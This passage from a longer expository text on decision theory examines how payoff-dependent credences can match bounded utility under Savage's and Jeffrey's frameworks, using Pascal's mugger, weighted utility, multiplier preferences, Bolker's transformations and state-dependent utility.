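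The third rule is the natural one for someone who doubts large payoffs, and it works for any number of states. It divides each state's ordinary probability by 1 plus the payoff in that state. Since 1/(1 + *x*) equals 1 − *u*(*x*), the results add up to 1 − *v*, and dividing them by this total turns them into probabilities. Before this rescaling, each state contributes *p* × *x*/(1 + *x*), or *p* × *u*(*x*), to the expected payoff, and these contributions add up to *v*. After the rescaling, the expected payoff is *v*/(1 − *v*), which is *f*(*v*).

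The rescaling preserved the match, though it could easily have broken it. Robert Aumann pointed out to Savage in a 1971 letter that dividing a state's probability by some number and multiplying its utility by the same number doesn't affect any choice. Dividing by 1 + *x* and multiplying *x*/(1 + *x*) by 1 + *x* is an example, and it produced the unscaled credences in the first comparison of the two agents. Dillenberger and colleagues warn that this method doesn't generally yield probabilities that vary with the stakes, because the factor needed to make them add up to 1 also varies with the stakes and can change the ranking of acts. With this penalty, the factor depends on the stakes only through *v*, so two acts that were equally good remain equally good.

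### Which penalties work

Dividing by 1 + *x* may look like one choice among many. Suppose an agent measures payoffs by his own utility, multiplies each state's ordinary probability by some positive weight *w*(*x*) that depends continuously on the payoff there, and rescales. The sure-thing principle, P2, then permits only weights of the form

*w*(*x*) = 1/(α + β*x*)

for some constants α and β.

This agent values an act at *k* exactly when the sum of *p* × *w*(*x*) × (*x* − *k*) over all states is zero, since *k* is the weighted average of the payoffs. Take any payoffs *a* < *b* < *c* and an event *E* that is neither certain nor practically impossible. The proof compares two acts. Act *F* pays *b* in every state. Act *G* pays *b* outside *E*. Inside *E*, it pays *c* on a fraction λ of *E*'s probability and *a* on the rest.

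1. Choose λ so that *G* is also worth *b*. Such a λ exists because the value of *G* rises from below *b* to above it as λ goes from 0 to 1.
2. Outside *E*, replace *b* in both acts with a different payoff *d*. Act *F* is now worth some *k* strictly between *b* and *d*. The agent was indifferent between the acts and only their shared outcomes have changed, so by P2 *G* must be worth *k* too.
3. The two acts contribute the same amount to the sum outside *E*, so they must contribute the same amount inside it: *w*(*b*)(*b* − *k*) = λ*w*(*c*)(*c* − *k*) + (1 − λ)*w*(*a*)(*a* − *k*). Step 1 gives the same equation with *b* in place of *k*. Each side is a straight-line function of *k*, and two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Hence *w*(*b*) = λ*w*(*c*) + (1 − λ)*w*(*a*), and *bw*(*b*) = λ*cw*(*c*) + (1 − λ)*aw*(*a*).
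4. Now plot a point for each payoff *x*, with *w*(*x*) as one coordinate and *xw*(*x*) as the other. By step 3, the point for *b* lies on the line through the points for *a* and *c*. Since *b* could be any payoff between them, all the points lie on one line. The line misses the origin, because the ratio of the coordinates is *x*, which differs from point to point. So its equation is α*w*(*x*) + β*xw*(*x*) = 1 for some α and β, which rearranges to the formula above.

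Conversely, an agent with these weights satisfies P2, because he ranks acts by the ordinary expectation of *x*/(α + β*x*), or of *x* if β is zero.

If payoffs can be any non-negative number, the weights stay positive only when α > 0 and β ≥ 0. When β is zero, all the weights are equal and his credences don't depend on payoffs. Otherwise only the ratio of α to β is left to choose, and it determines how large a payoff has to be before the penalty matters much. Penalties of 1/(1 + *x*)² and 1/√(1 + *x*) both violate P2, the first because it is too steep and the second because it is not steep enough.

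An exponential penalty, as in Mayraz's rule, also violates P2. His pessimist with ψ = −1 valued an even-chance bet that paid nothing for losing at 0.269 when the prize was 1 and 0.238 when it was 2. Suppose both bets instead pay 1 for losing. The bet with a prize of 1 is then worth exactly 1, and the bet with a prize of 2 is worth more than 1, because it pays at least 1 and may pay 2. So she prefers the smaller prize when losing pays nothing, but the larger prize when losing pays 1. P2 rules out this reversal because, in each case, both bets pay the same if she loses.

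Threats are harder to accommodate. If losses can be as large as you like, α + β*x* eventually reaches zero or below unless β is zero, so no penalty that depends only on the payoff in each state can cover both unlimited gains and unlimited losses. A rule that depends on all of an act's payoffs can cover both. Take *u*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which lies between −1 and 1, and *f*(*z*) = *z*/(1 − |*z*|), which again turns *u*(*x*) into *x*. When the payoff in the other state is zero, the two-state formula gives a credence of *p*/(1 + (1 − *p*)|*x*|), so a threat to take away 999 units gets about one in a million, just like a promise of 999. With more states, some set of probabilities always fits, but the agent has to know all of an act's payoffs to work out his credence in any one of them.

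### The link to weighted utility

An agent who reweights probabilities by payoff already has a place in the literature. In 1983 the economist Soo Hong Chew proposed *weighted expected utility*, which Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, defines for a lottery with known chances as

the sum of *u*(*x*)*w*(*x*)*p*(*x*) divided by the sum of *w*(*x*)*p*(*x*).

This is the rule in the proof, with Chew's *u* as the agent's own measure of payoffs. Chew meant the theory to be more permissive than expected utility. If lotteries over three prizes are plotted as points in a triangle, an expected utility maximiser's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Under weighted utility they are still straight but need not be parallel, which allows some common patterns of choice that expected utility excludes. The lines are parallel in the special case where the weights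 have the form 1/(α + β*x*).

Lin fixes the scale so that each person has only one description. The worst prize has a utility of 0, the best has a utility of 1, and both have a weight of 1. If the falling-credence agent faces prizes of 0, 1 and 9 units, his utilities are 0, 1 and 9 and his weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/10. On Lin's scale, his weights become 1 for every prize and his utilities become 0, 5/9 and 1. These are the bounded-utility agent's utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 divided by 0.9, so the convention gives both agents the same description, although the falling-credence agent's choices don't require it.

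*Subjectively weighted linear utility* (1987) extends Chew's theory from known chances to states of the world. Its probabilities may depend on the consequences attached to events, and expected utility is again a special case. In *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, Bordley and Hazen (1991) connect this theory with reasoning closer to Pascal's own. They show that, under reasonable conditions, an expected utility maximiser may act as though she were maximising weighted utility if she is suspicious, meaning that she treats the payoff in a state as information about how probable that state is. An observer could therefore think that Pascal violates expected utility theory when he has only used the size of the promised payoff to judge how probable it is.

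### Worst-case beliefs

There is a way to rescue the exponential penalty, but it adds a term to the value of an act. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent wanted to describe someone who has a best guess *q* about the probabilities but doesn't fully trust it. In their model of 2001, she imagines that nature picks the probabilities to hurt her and pays a price for straying from *q*. The value of an act is the minimum, over all probability distributions *p*, of

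(expected utility under *p*) + θ × *R*(*p*‖*q*).

Here *R*(*p*‖*q*) is relative entropy, the average of ln(*p*/*q*) under *p*. It is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they diverge. θ measures how much she trusts her guess, since a high θ penalizes nature heavily for departing from it. Theorists call these *multiplier preferences*.

Solving the minimisation shows that the worst distribution multiplies each state's probability by *e* to the power −*u*/θ and rescales. That is Mayraz's exponential rule with ψ = −1/θ. For a bet on an even chance with θ = 1 and nothing for losing, the tilted credences are the ones his pessimist had:

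| Prize | Tilted credence in winning | Expected utility | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.189 | 0.030 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.328 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.142 | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As the prize grows, expected utility alone rises to a peak and then falls, which was the pessimist's problem with larger prizes. The total keeps rising because Nature has to choose a more extreme distribution to spoil a larger prize, and the added term raises the act's value as the distribution becomes more extreme.

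The total equals −θ ln(*E*), where *E* is the average of exp(−*u*/θ) under the original guess *q*. It rises exactly when the expectation of −exp(−*u*/θ) under *q* rises, so the cautious agent makes the same choices as someone who trusts *q* completely and has −exp(−*u*/θ) as her utility function, which can't exceed zero even if *u* grows without limit. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that choices among Savage's acts therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, though choices that also involve known odds can.

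Relative entropy is special here, as 1/(α + β*x*) was among the earlier penalties. Strzalecki considers a broad class of models in which nature incurs a penalty for choosing a distribution. He shows that, when acts can have lotteries as outcomes, only the models whose penalty is θ times relative entropy satisfy the sure-thing principle. With any other measure of distance, the agent's choices don't reduce to expected utility in this way.

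This agent handles the stranger's promise as well as the others do. If *q* gives the promise a probability of 1 in 1,000 and θ is 1, no promise is worth more than −ln(0.999), or about 0.0010005 units. But −exp(−*u*/θ) has no lower bound. If the stranger threatens a loss of 20 units, and *q* gives this the same 1 in 1,000 chance, nature raises the probability to more than 0.99999, and she would accept a certain loss of up to about 13 units to be rid of him.

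### No single state of belief

This equivalence requires the falling-credence agent's beliefs to change with the stakes. His credence that the stranger will pay is 1 in 1,000 when nothing is at stake, 1 in 1,999 when one unit is, and 1 in 999,001 when 999 units are. If he compares two acts with different stakes, he has to use two of these figures at once. His credences within each act obey the usual rules, so they add up to 1, but he has no single set of credences that applies to every act.

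He also has to treat unrelated events as correlated. Suppose he will win one unit for each of two coins that lands heads, and would ordinarily consider the coins fair and independent. If he divides the ordinary probability of each state by 1 plus its total payoff, then rescales the results to sum to 1, his credence that the second coin will land heads is 5/14. It is 2/5 given that the first lands heads and 1/3 given that it lands tails. He doesn't think one coin affects the other. The correlation arises because the second unit reduces a state's weight by a smaller proportion than the first.

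Credences also vary from act to act in other models of uncertainty. In the *maxmin* model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Dillenberger and colleagues point out that she, too, will typically use different probabilities for different acts, but that her choices will typically violate Savage's axioms. They construct their own pessimist's probabilities so that his choices always satisfy the axioms.

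A probability that falls as the stakes rise can sometimes be accurate. In the 2012 version, Dillenberger and colleagues describe someone about to perform a task for a large reward. The stakes make him anxious, the anxiety makes him more likely to fail, and if he foresees this, he is right to lower his credence in success. This explanation doesn't apply to rain in Ghana, because his anxiety doesn't affect the weather.

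### Savage's uniqueness and boundedness results

Savage proved that a consistent person has exactly one probability function, but his result covers only representations that use the same probability function for every act. It doesn't cover the representation of the falling-credence agent, whose probability function varies with the stake. This agent's utility function is *x* instead of *x*/(1 + *x*), which is more than a change of unit or zero point. No single probability function reproduces his choices with the new utilities, so he needs a different one for each stake.

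The theorem that P7 forces utility to be bounded applies to the utility function that goes with fixed probabilities. For his preferences, that function is *x*/(1 + *x*), which is bounded, so the theorem doesn't rule out the unbounded utility he uses with payoff-dependent probabilities. The proof relied on a coin whose chances stay the same whatever the prizes, and he now doubts that the coin's chances are fixed as well.

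We can use that proof to work out how much he values the plain ticket, which has prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The ordinary expectation of *x*/(1 + *x*) is 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 and so on, or about 0.7645, so the ticket is worth 0.7645/0.2355 to him, or about 3.25 units. His credence in heads on the first toss is about 0.71. The chance that the first heads comes on the tenth toss is ordinarily 1 in 1,024, but he puts it at about 1 in 247,000 because the prize would be 1,024 units.

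## The same choices in Jeffrey's theory

The falling-credence agent needs different credences for different acts in Savage's theory, but only one set of credences in the theory Richard Jeffrey published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). With that one set, the agent can still rank everything as a bounded-utility agent does. However, this match covers fewer cases than the one in Savage's theory, and it fails for an agent who doubts large threats as much as large promises.

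### Propositions instead of acts and outcomes

Savage gave probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, and asked people to rank acts. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, such as "The mugger is honest", "I receive a million happy days" and "I hand over my wallet". A person ranks these propositions by how much she would welcome the news that each is true.

One reason for doing without separate outcomes is that their value also depends on belief. One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so her preferences about the swim depend on how likely she thinks this is. He considers this a strong objection to Savage's distinction, though perhaps not a conclusive one.

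The value of a proposition is its *desirability*. As Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains, it is an average over the ways the proposition can be true, weighted by their probability. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true,

*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

Suppose a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10 and a swim with cramp −20. If the swimmer puts the chance of cramp at 0.05, the swim has a desirability of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. If she hears that the water is cold and raises the chance to 0.2, the desirability falls to 4, although she likes swimming and dislikes cramp as much as before.

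An act is a proposition that a person can make true, and Jeffrey originally advised choosing the act with the highest desirability. Critics say this advice goes wrong when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. In an example that Broome takes from the philosopher David Lewis, you and a twin who thinks very much as you do must each act nice or nasty. You get 5 if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. If you think there is a 0.9 chance she will do whatever you do, acting nice has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nasty has one of 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect hers, and you get more by being nasty whatever she does.

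Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory gives a good account of which news is better, even if it doesn't determine what you should do. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, also rejects the theory as a guide to action but argues that every reasonable decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of belief and desire.

### A weaker test of probability

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory. They must be complete, transitive and, in a technical sense, continuous. Every proposition that could be true must also be endlessly divisible into more specific ones. The two most important axioms are averaging and impartiality. Under averaging, if *A* and *B* are incompatible and one is better, "*A* or *B*" ranks between them. Impartiality plays the same role as P4 in Savage's theory.

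Savage finds out whether a person thinks two events equally probable by staking the same prize on each. Bolker can't attach prizes to events at will, so he takes two incompatible propositions *A* and *B* that the person finds equally good, and a third, *C*, that is incompatible with both and worse. If she prefers "*A* or *C*" to "*B* or *C*", she must think *A* more probable than *B*, because a more probable *A* gives *C* less weight in the average. If she is indifferent, she thinks *A* and *B* equally probable. Impartiality requires that a finding of equal probability not depend on which *C* she considers.

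This test can compare the probabilities of two propositions only if they are equally good, whereas Savage's method can compare any two events. Bolker's axioms provide no direct way to compare the probabilities of propositions that differ in value, so they allow credences that fall as the payoff rises.

### Exchanging one probability function for another

Bolker proved that anyone who satisfies his axioms has a probability function *P* and a desirability function *V* that represent her ranking. He also found all the other pairs that represent the same ranking. They have the form

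*P′*(*X*) = *P*(*X*)(*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

*V′*(*X*) = (*aV*(*X*) + *b*) / (*cV*(*X*) + *d*)

for constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0.
- *cV*(*X*) + *d* is greater than 0 for every proposition *X* in the ranking.
- *P′* gives a probability of 1 to a proposition that has to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't".

To see why these pairs work, multiply the averaging formula by the probability of "*A* or *B*". The result is that *P* × *V* adds up across incompatible propositions, just as *P* does. *P′* is *c* times this product plus *d* times *P*, so it adds up too and can serve as a probability. The product *P′* × *V′* equals *a* times the old product plus *b* times *P*, so it also adds up, which makes *V′* an average weighted by *P′*. The ranking stays the same because

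*V′*(*X*) − *V′*(*Y*) = (*ad* − *bc*)(*V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*)) / [(*cV*(*X*) + *d*)(*cV*(*Y*) + *d*)],

and the three conditions make everything on the right positive except *V*(*X*) − *V*(*Y*) itself.

If *c* is 0, the credences stay the same and only the unit and zero point of desirability can change, as in Savage's theory. Good propositions become more probable relative to bad ones if *c* is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

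### A jackpot that is a million times less likely

Suppose a person will receive 0, 9 or 999,999 units of some good, with ordinary probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The bounded-utility agent uses these probabilities and values *x* units at *x*/(1 + *x*), so the three payoffs have desirabilities of 0, 0.9 and 0.999999.

The falling-credence agent values *x* units at *x*. He divides each probability by 1 plus the payoff, which gives 0.9, 0.009 and 0.00000001, and then divides the results by their total of about 0.909 to get credences of about 0.990, 0.0099 and 0.000000011. Dividing by 1 + *x* is the same as multiplying by 1 − *V*, so this is Bolker's transformation with *a* = *d* ≈ 1.1, *b* = 0 and *c* ≈ −1.1.

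| News | Desirability for the bounded-utility agent | Desirability for the falling-credence agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 999,999 | 0.0110 | 0.0111 |
| 0 or 9 | 0.0818 | 0.0891 |
| 0, 9 or 999,999 (no news) | 0.0910 | 0.1001 |
| 9 units | 0.9 | 9 |
| 9 or 999,999 | 0.9100 | 10.11 |
| 999,999 units | 0.999999 | 999,999 |

He thinks the jackpot is nearly a million times less likely than she does, and his utility is unbounded, but they rank all seven pieces of news the same way. He uses the same three credences throughout the table.

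Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage’s model of decision making*, show how the equivalent pairs are related when there are finitely many outcomes. Their character Eve has sent a paper to a journal, which may reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. Suppose she thinks the three equally likely and values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Numbers from another of their examples give an equivalent description, in which she is more optimistic about the paper but thinks acceptance a smaller improvement on a revision:

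| | Rejection | Revision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary utility | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| More optimistic credence | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Matching utility | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |
| More pessimistic credence | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Matching utility | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last two rows follow from the same formula. Eve's credence in acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3, provided that the utility of a revision is one and a half times that credence. Samet and Schmeidler prove that the possible credences always form a line from pessimism to optimism, an idea that the logician Kurt Gödel had suggested to Jeffrey for Jeffrey's theory.

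Some of Eve's credences are the same in every equivalent description. For example, if Alice is one of the editors who might handle the paper, they all give the same probability that she handled it, given that the journal accepted it. Eve doesn't care who handles an accepted paper, so Bolker's test can compare the different ways the paper could be accepted.

### When only one probability function fits

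A credence can depend on payoffs in this way only if *c* is not 0. But *cV* + *d* must be positive for every proposition. If desirability has no ceiling, *c* cannot be negative, because some proposition would be good enough to make *cV* + *d* negative. Likewise, *c* cannot be positive if desirability has no floor. So if *V* is unbounded in both directions, *c* must be 0, *d* must be 1, and there is only one probability function.

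If *V* has a ceiling or a floor, *c* can always take some value other than 0. Broome notes that a utility function with only a ceiling or only a floor can always be transformed into one with both. Conversely, a utility function that approaches a ceiling without reaching it can be transformed into one with no ceiling, as in the jackpot example. He infers that unbounded utility need not mean that anything is extremely desirable.

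The question is then whether anyone's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions. Joyce thinks that no one's should be, because of the St. Petersburg gamble, and concludes that beliefs will normally not be unique in Jeffrey's theory. Broome does not think the gamble rules out unbounded desirabilities, because building it requires giving each prize a chosen probability, and in Jeffrey's theory prospects keep the probabilities that the person actually gives them. But he complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey explains in intuitive terms what preferences that are unbounded in both directions are like. Such preferences cannot have a best or a worst proposition, but some bounded preferences also lack both.

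### The transformation as a picture

One can draw each proposition as a point, with its probability *P* as the horizontal coordinate and *P* × *V* as the vertical one. The line from the origin to the point has slope *V*, so a greater slope means better news. If *A* and *B* are incompatible, the coordinates of "*A* or *B*" are the sums of theirs, so one can find its point by drawing an arrow from the origin to each and placing the arrow for *B* at the end of the arrow for *A*.

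In the jackpot example, the bounded-utility agent's three points are (0.9, 0), (0.09, 0.081) and (0.01, 0.00999999). Sliding each point left by its own height moves them to (0.9, 0), (0.009, 0.081) and (0.00000001, 0.00999999), and their slopes become 0, 9 and 999,999. If we then scale both coordinates up by about 10 per cent, the horizontal coordinates add up to 1 again and are the falling-credence agent's credences.

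Stretching the picture vertically changes the unit of utility, and sliding each point upwards in proportion to its probability adds a constant to every utility. These are familiar changes of scale, but Savage's theory doesn't allow sliding points sideways in proportion to their height. All these movements keep the lines in the same order of steepness, as long as every point stays to the right of the vertical axis, where probabilities are positive.

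The jackpot now lies just to the right of that axis. If other points lay on ever steeper lines, even a small slide to the left would carry some of them across the axis. If the lines to points below the horizontal axis fell ever more steeply, even a small slide to the right would carry some of those points across too. When lines of both kinds get steeper without limit, the points can't slide either way.

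### Paying the mugger becomes evidence against him

The falling-credence agent can use one set of credences because he treats his own acts as evidence. Suppose the wallet is worth one unit, the mugger promises 9,999 units, and the ordinary credence that the mugger is honest is 1 in 1,000, whether or not he gets the wallet. Jeffrey's theory also needs probabilities for the acts, so suppose the bounded-utility agent thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse. Dividing each probability by (1 + payoff) and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1 gives the last column.

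| Possibility | Payoff | Ordinary credence | Falling credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, and he is honest | 9,999 | 0.0005 | 0.00000007 |
| Pay, and he is a fraud | 0 | 0.4995 | 0.6664 |
| Keep the wallet, and he is honest | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Keep the wallet, and he is a fraud | 1 | 0.4995 | 0.3332 |

The falling-credence agent still has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the mugger is honest given that he keeps the wallet, but only about 1 in 10 million given that he pays. He therefore treats the news that he will pay as strong evidence that the mugger is a fraud, although paying doesn't make the mugger dishonest. His credence that he will pay is also about two thirds, because the transformation raises the probability of bad news and paying is bad news.

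These conditional credences are the same ones he had in Savage's theory when he divided by 1 plus the payoff separately for each act. Jeffrey's theory combines them into one probability function by assigning probabilities to the acts too. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, report that Isaac Levi thought probabilities for one's own acts had no sensible interpretation, but that Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them as meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

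The match also depends on Jeffrey's rule for evaluating acts. Given that the agent pays, the promise is worth about 0.001 units to him, so he keeps the wallet, as the bounded-utility agent does. If he ignored what his act indicates, as a causal decision theorist would, and used his overall credence in the mugger's honesty (about 1 in 3,000), paying would seem to be worth about 3.3 units. That is more than the wallet is worth, so he would pay. The bounded-utility agent would refuse by either method, because her credence in the mugger's honesty doesn't depend on what she does.

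### Promises and threats together

All the payoffs so far have been zero or more. To cover threats, which have negative payoffs, one might again give the bounded-utility agent the utility *x*/(1 + |*x*|) and have the falling-credence agent divide each credence by 1 + |*x*|. He would then doubt a threat as much as a promise of the same size.

These two agents disagree about some choices, such as one between a certain gain of 1 unit and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 99 units and a 40 per cent chance of losing 99. The bounded-utility agent values the gamble at 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.99, or 0.198, and the certain gain at 0.5, so she prefers the certain gain. The falling-credence agent divides both of the gamble's chances by 100, but they return to 60 and 40 per cent when he rescales them to add up to 1. He values the gamble at 59.4 − 39.6, or 19.8 units, and the certain gain at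 1, so he prefers the gamble.

His equal doubts about gaining and losing cancel out, while he still counts every unit at face value. No adjustment of the scale can help, because Bolker's theorem requires the factor that multiplies each credence to be *cV* + *d*, a straight-line function of the bounded utility *V*. The factor 1/(1 + |*x*|) equals 1 − |*V*|, which rises until *V* reaches 0 and then falls, so it is not a straight-line function.

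A multiplier that is linear in *V* can lower the credence in large gains only by raising the credence in large losses. Multiplying by 1 − *V* reduces the credence in the gain from 0.6 to about 0.007 and raises the credence in the loss from 0.4 to about 0.993. The matching utility is *V*/(1 − *V*), under which gaining 99 units is worth 99 but losing 99 is worth only about −0.5.

| How the agent evaluates | 60% chance of +99, 40% chance of −99 | +1 for certain |
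|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility, ordinary credences | 0.198 | 0.5 |
| Units at face value, credences divided by 1 + \|payoff\| | 19.8 | 1 |
| Utility *V*/(1 − *V*), credences multiplied by 1 − *V* | 0.247 | 1 |

The last agent agrees with the bounded-utility agent about everything, but his scepticism is one-sided. He hardly believes in large promises, readily believes in large threats, and treats no loss as worse than −1/2.

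In Savage's theory, a sceptic about both gains and losses could match the bounded-utility agent because his credence in a state could depend on all of an act's payoffs. In Jeffrey's theory he has a single probability function, so he can't adjust his credences to each act. If he counts unlimited gains and losses at face value, his desirabilities are unbounded in both directions. No bounded utility function then represents his ranking, so his choices would differ from those of every bounded-utility agent.

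### Is Savage's unique probability a merit?

Savage can rule out most of these exchanges because he asks for more preferences. Suppose we ask Eve to compare her actual situation with one in which the circumstances that would lead to acceptance lead to rejection instead, and vice versa. If she thinks acceptance and rejection are equally likely, she is indifferent. On the more optimistic description, with credences of 1/6 and 1/2, she prefers things as they are. Samet and Schmeidler prove more generally that if a person has desirability rankings for a large enough family of acts, and the rankings fit together in certain ways, then exactly one probability function represents them all, and utility is fixed except for its unit and zero point. One of their conditions is that the person's judgements of which events are more likely stay the same from act to act.

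This is the argument for Savage's approach. Eve's preferences about her actual paper underdetermine her beliefs, but that may be because we haven't asked her enough questions.

Critics answer that the extra questions often make no sense. Savage's theory might require someone to rank a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although, as Broome says, no coin can settle the weather. She has to imagine a world where causes work differently and say how much she would like it. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that a model of an agent should not force her to rank anything she is certain cannot happen.

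Joyce calls the uniqueness results of theories that rival Jeffrey's "mostly smoke and mirrors". For any two events *X* and *Y*, these theories need two prospects, one whose outcome if *X* happens is exactly as good as the other's outcome if *Y* happens. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his 1999 book, he gives the example of an asteroid that destroys all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of worldwide peace and happiness. The economist Peter Fishburn's version of decision theory requires an act that would make up for the difference between them, and Joyce doubts that such an act exists.

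The complaint is weaker against more recent versions of Savage's theory. Steele and Stefánsson report that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 while assuming only two constant acts (acts with the same outcome in every state). Jeffrey's theory is also demanding, because a person must rank every pair of propositions, however remote. Defenders can reply that her ranking need not already be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view, following Jeffrey, that rationality requires only that she could coherently extend her preferences to a complete ranking.

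A weaker assumption would also exclude the exchange. Suppose a person thinks that choosing an act is never evidence about the states its outcome depends on, and that some of her acts have something at stake on those states while others have nothing. Her credence in the mugger's honesty must then be the same whether she pays or keeps the wallet. The ordinary credences in the mugger example meet this condition and the transformed ones don't, so *c* has to be 0. Many real choices seem to be like this. Buying a raffle ticket, for example, is no evidence about which number will come up. But the assumption is about her beliefs, and her ranking of propositions fits both the credences that satisfy it and those that violate it. Savage therefore has to build the assumption into his framework or learn from some other source that it is true of her.

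### Adding a ranking by confidence

Joyce's remedy is to represent a person's beliefs directly, with a confidence ranking in addition to her preference ranking. The confidence ranking records which of any two propositions she is more confident in.

The axioms for this second ranking require it to be complete and transitive and to put a logical truth above a contradiction. Adding the same alternative to two propositions must not change how they compare if it is incompatible with both, as in Savage's order of events. Joyce adds a continuity condition and requires that every proposition the agent gives any credence to divide into less probable ones. The mathematician C. Villegas proved in 1964 that exactly one probability function fits a confidence ranking of this kind.

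Joyce then links the two rankings by requiring her to be more confident in *X* than in *Y* if every probability function that fits her preferences makes *X* more probable. With the further axioms in his 1999 book, the two rankings together fix her probability function, and her desirability function except for its unit and zero point.

If Eve is as confident that the journal will accept her paper as that it will reject it, that comparison alone rules out every description except the one with equal credences.

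Coin tosses can do the same for the jackpot. The results of ten tosses unrelated to the payoffs are neither good news nor bad, so every transformation leaves their probabilities unchanged, and both agents give ten heads a probability of 1 in 1,024. The bounded-utility agent gives the jackpot a probability of 1 in 100, so she is more confident in it than in ten heads, while the falling-credence agent gives it about 1 in 91 million and is far more confident in ten heads.

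Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage had hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from conditions on preference alone. Joyce's approach needs separate axioms for those laws. He proves that if someone's preferences are bounded, her confidence ranking could violate the laws of probability without conflicting with those preferences.

One could avoid this result by saying that a rational person has only the beliefs that her preferences force on her. Joyce rejects this because the strength of her desires would then limit what she could believe. If her desires were mild enough to be bounded, she could not have a view about whether some very good propositions were more likely than some very bad ones, although she could form one if she cared more. In his example, a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire has no preferences from which to recover a probability, but she can still think that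 some events are unlikely.

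## What observations could separate belief from value

An observer who could see Joyce's confidence ranking could distinguish the falling-credence agent from the bounded-utility agent. But observers usually see only choices, and in Savage's theory the two agents can make all the same choices. Economists use the term *identification* for recovering a person's actual beliefs and values from what others can observe. Identification is difficult even when credences never depend on payoffs, because money can matter more in some states than in others.

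### Mr Smith's bets

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, described Mr Smith, whose gravely ill wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants his opinion before she agrees to the operation, so she asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

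Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success, and would enjoy every pound half as much if she died. A ticket that pays £100 if she lives is worth 1/2 × 100, or 50, to him. A ticket that pays £100 if she dies is worth 1/2 × 50, or 25. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and using Savage's method, we would infer that he thinks success twice as likely as failure. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, we would infer that he is certain she will live.

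Some of Mr Smith's other possible reactions to her death would violate Savage's axioms, although a change in the scale of his utility would not. He could violate P4 if her death made him more cautious with money, and he would violate P3 if it made him an ascetic who prefers less money to more.

The general argument takes one line. Let *p*(*s*) be a person's probability for state *s*, and let *q*(*s*) be any other probability that is positive in every state. Then

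*p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *u*(*x*).

If we replace *p* with *q* and multiply the utility in each state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), every act keeps its expected utility. As Baccelli remarks in *Expected Utility in 3D*, one could therefore assign the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies the axioms and attribute all their differences to utility.

Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes in too little detail. "£100 and my wife has died" is a different outcome from "£100 and my wife has lived", so neither needs a utility that varies with the state. Baccelli objects that this creates impossible acts, such as one that delivers "£100 and my wife has lived" in states where she dies. It also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists use the idea without difficulty. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes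 Savage as calling the problem serious but saying he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The difficulty also arises in ordinary cases, and *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates it with currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent among three tickets, one for each rate, that pay one dollar if that rate occurs. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she gives each rate a probability of 1/3.

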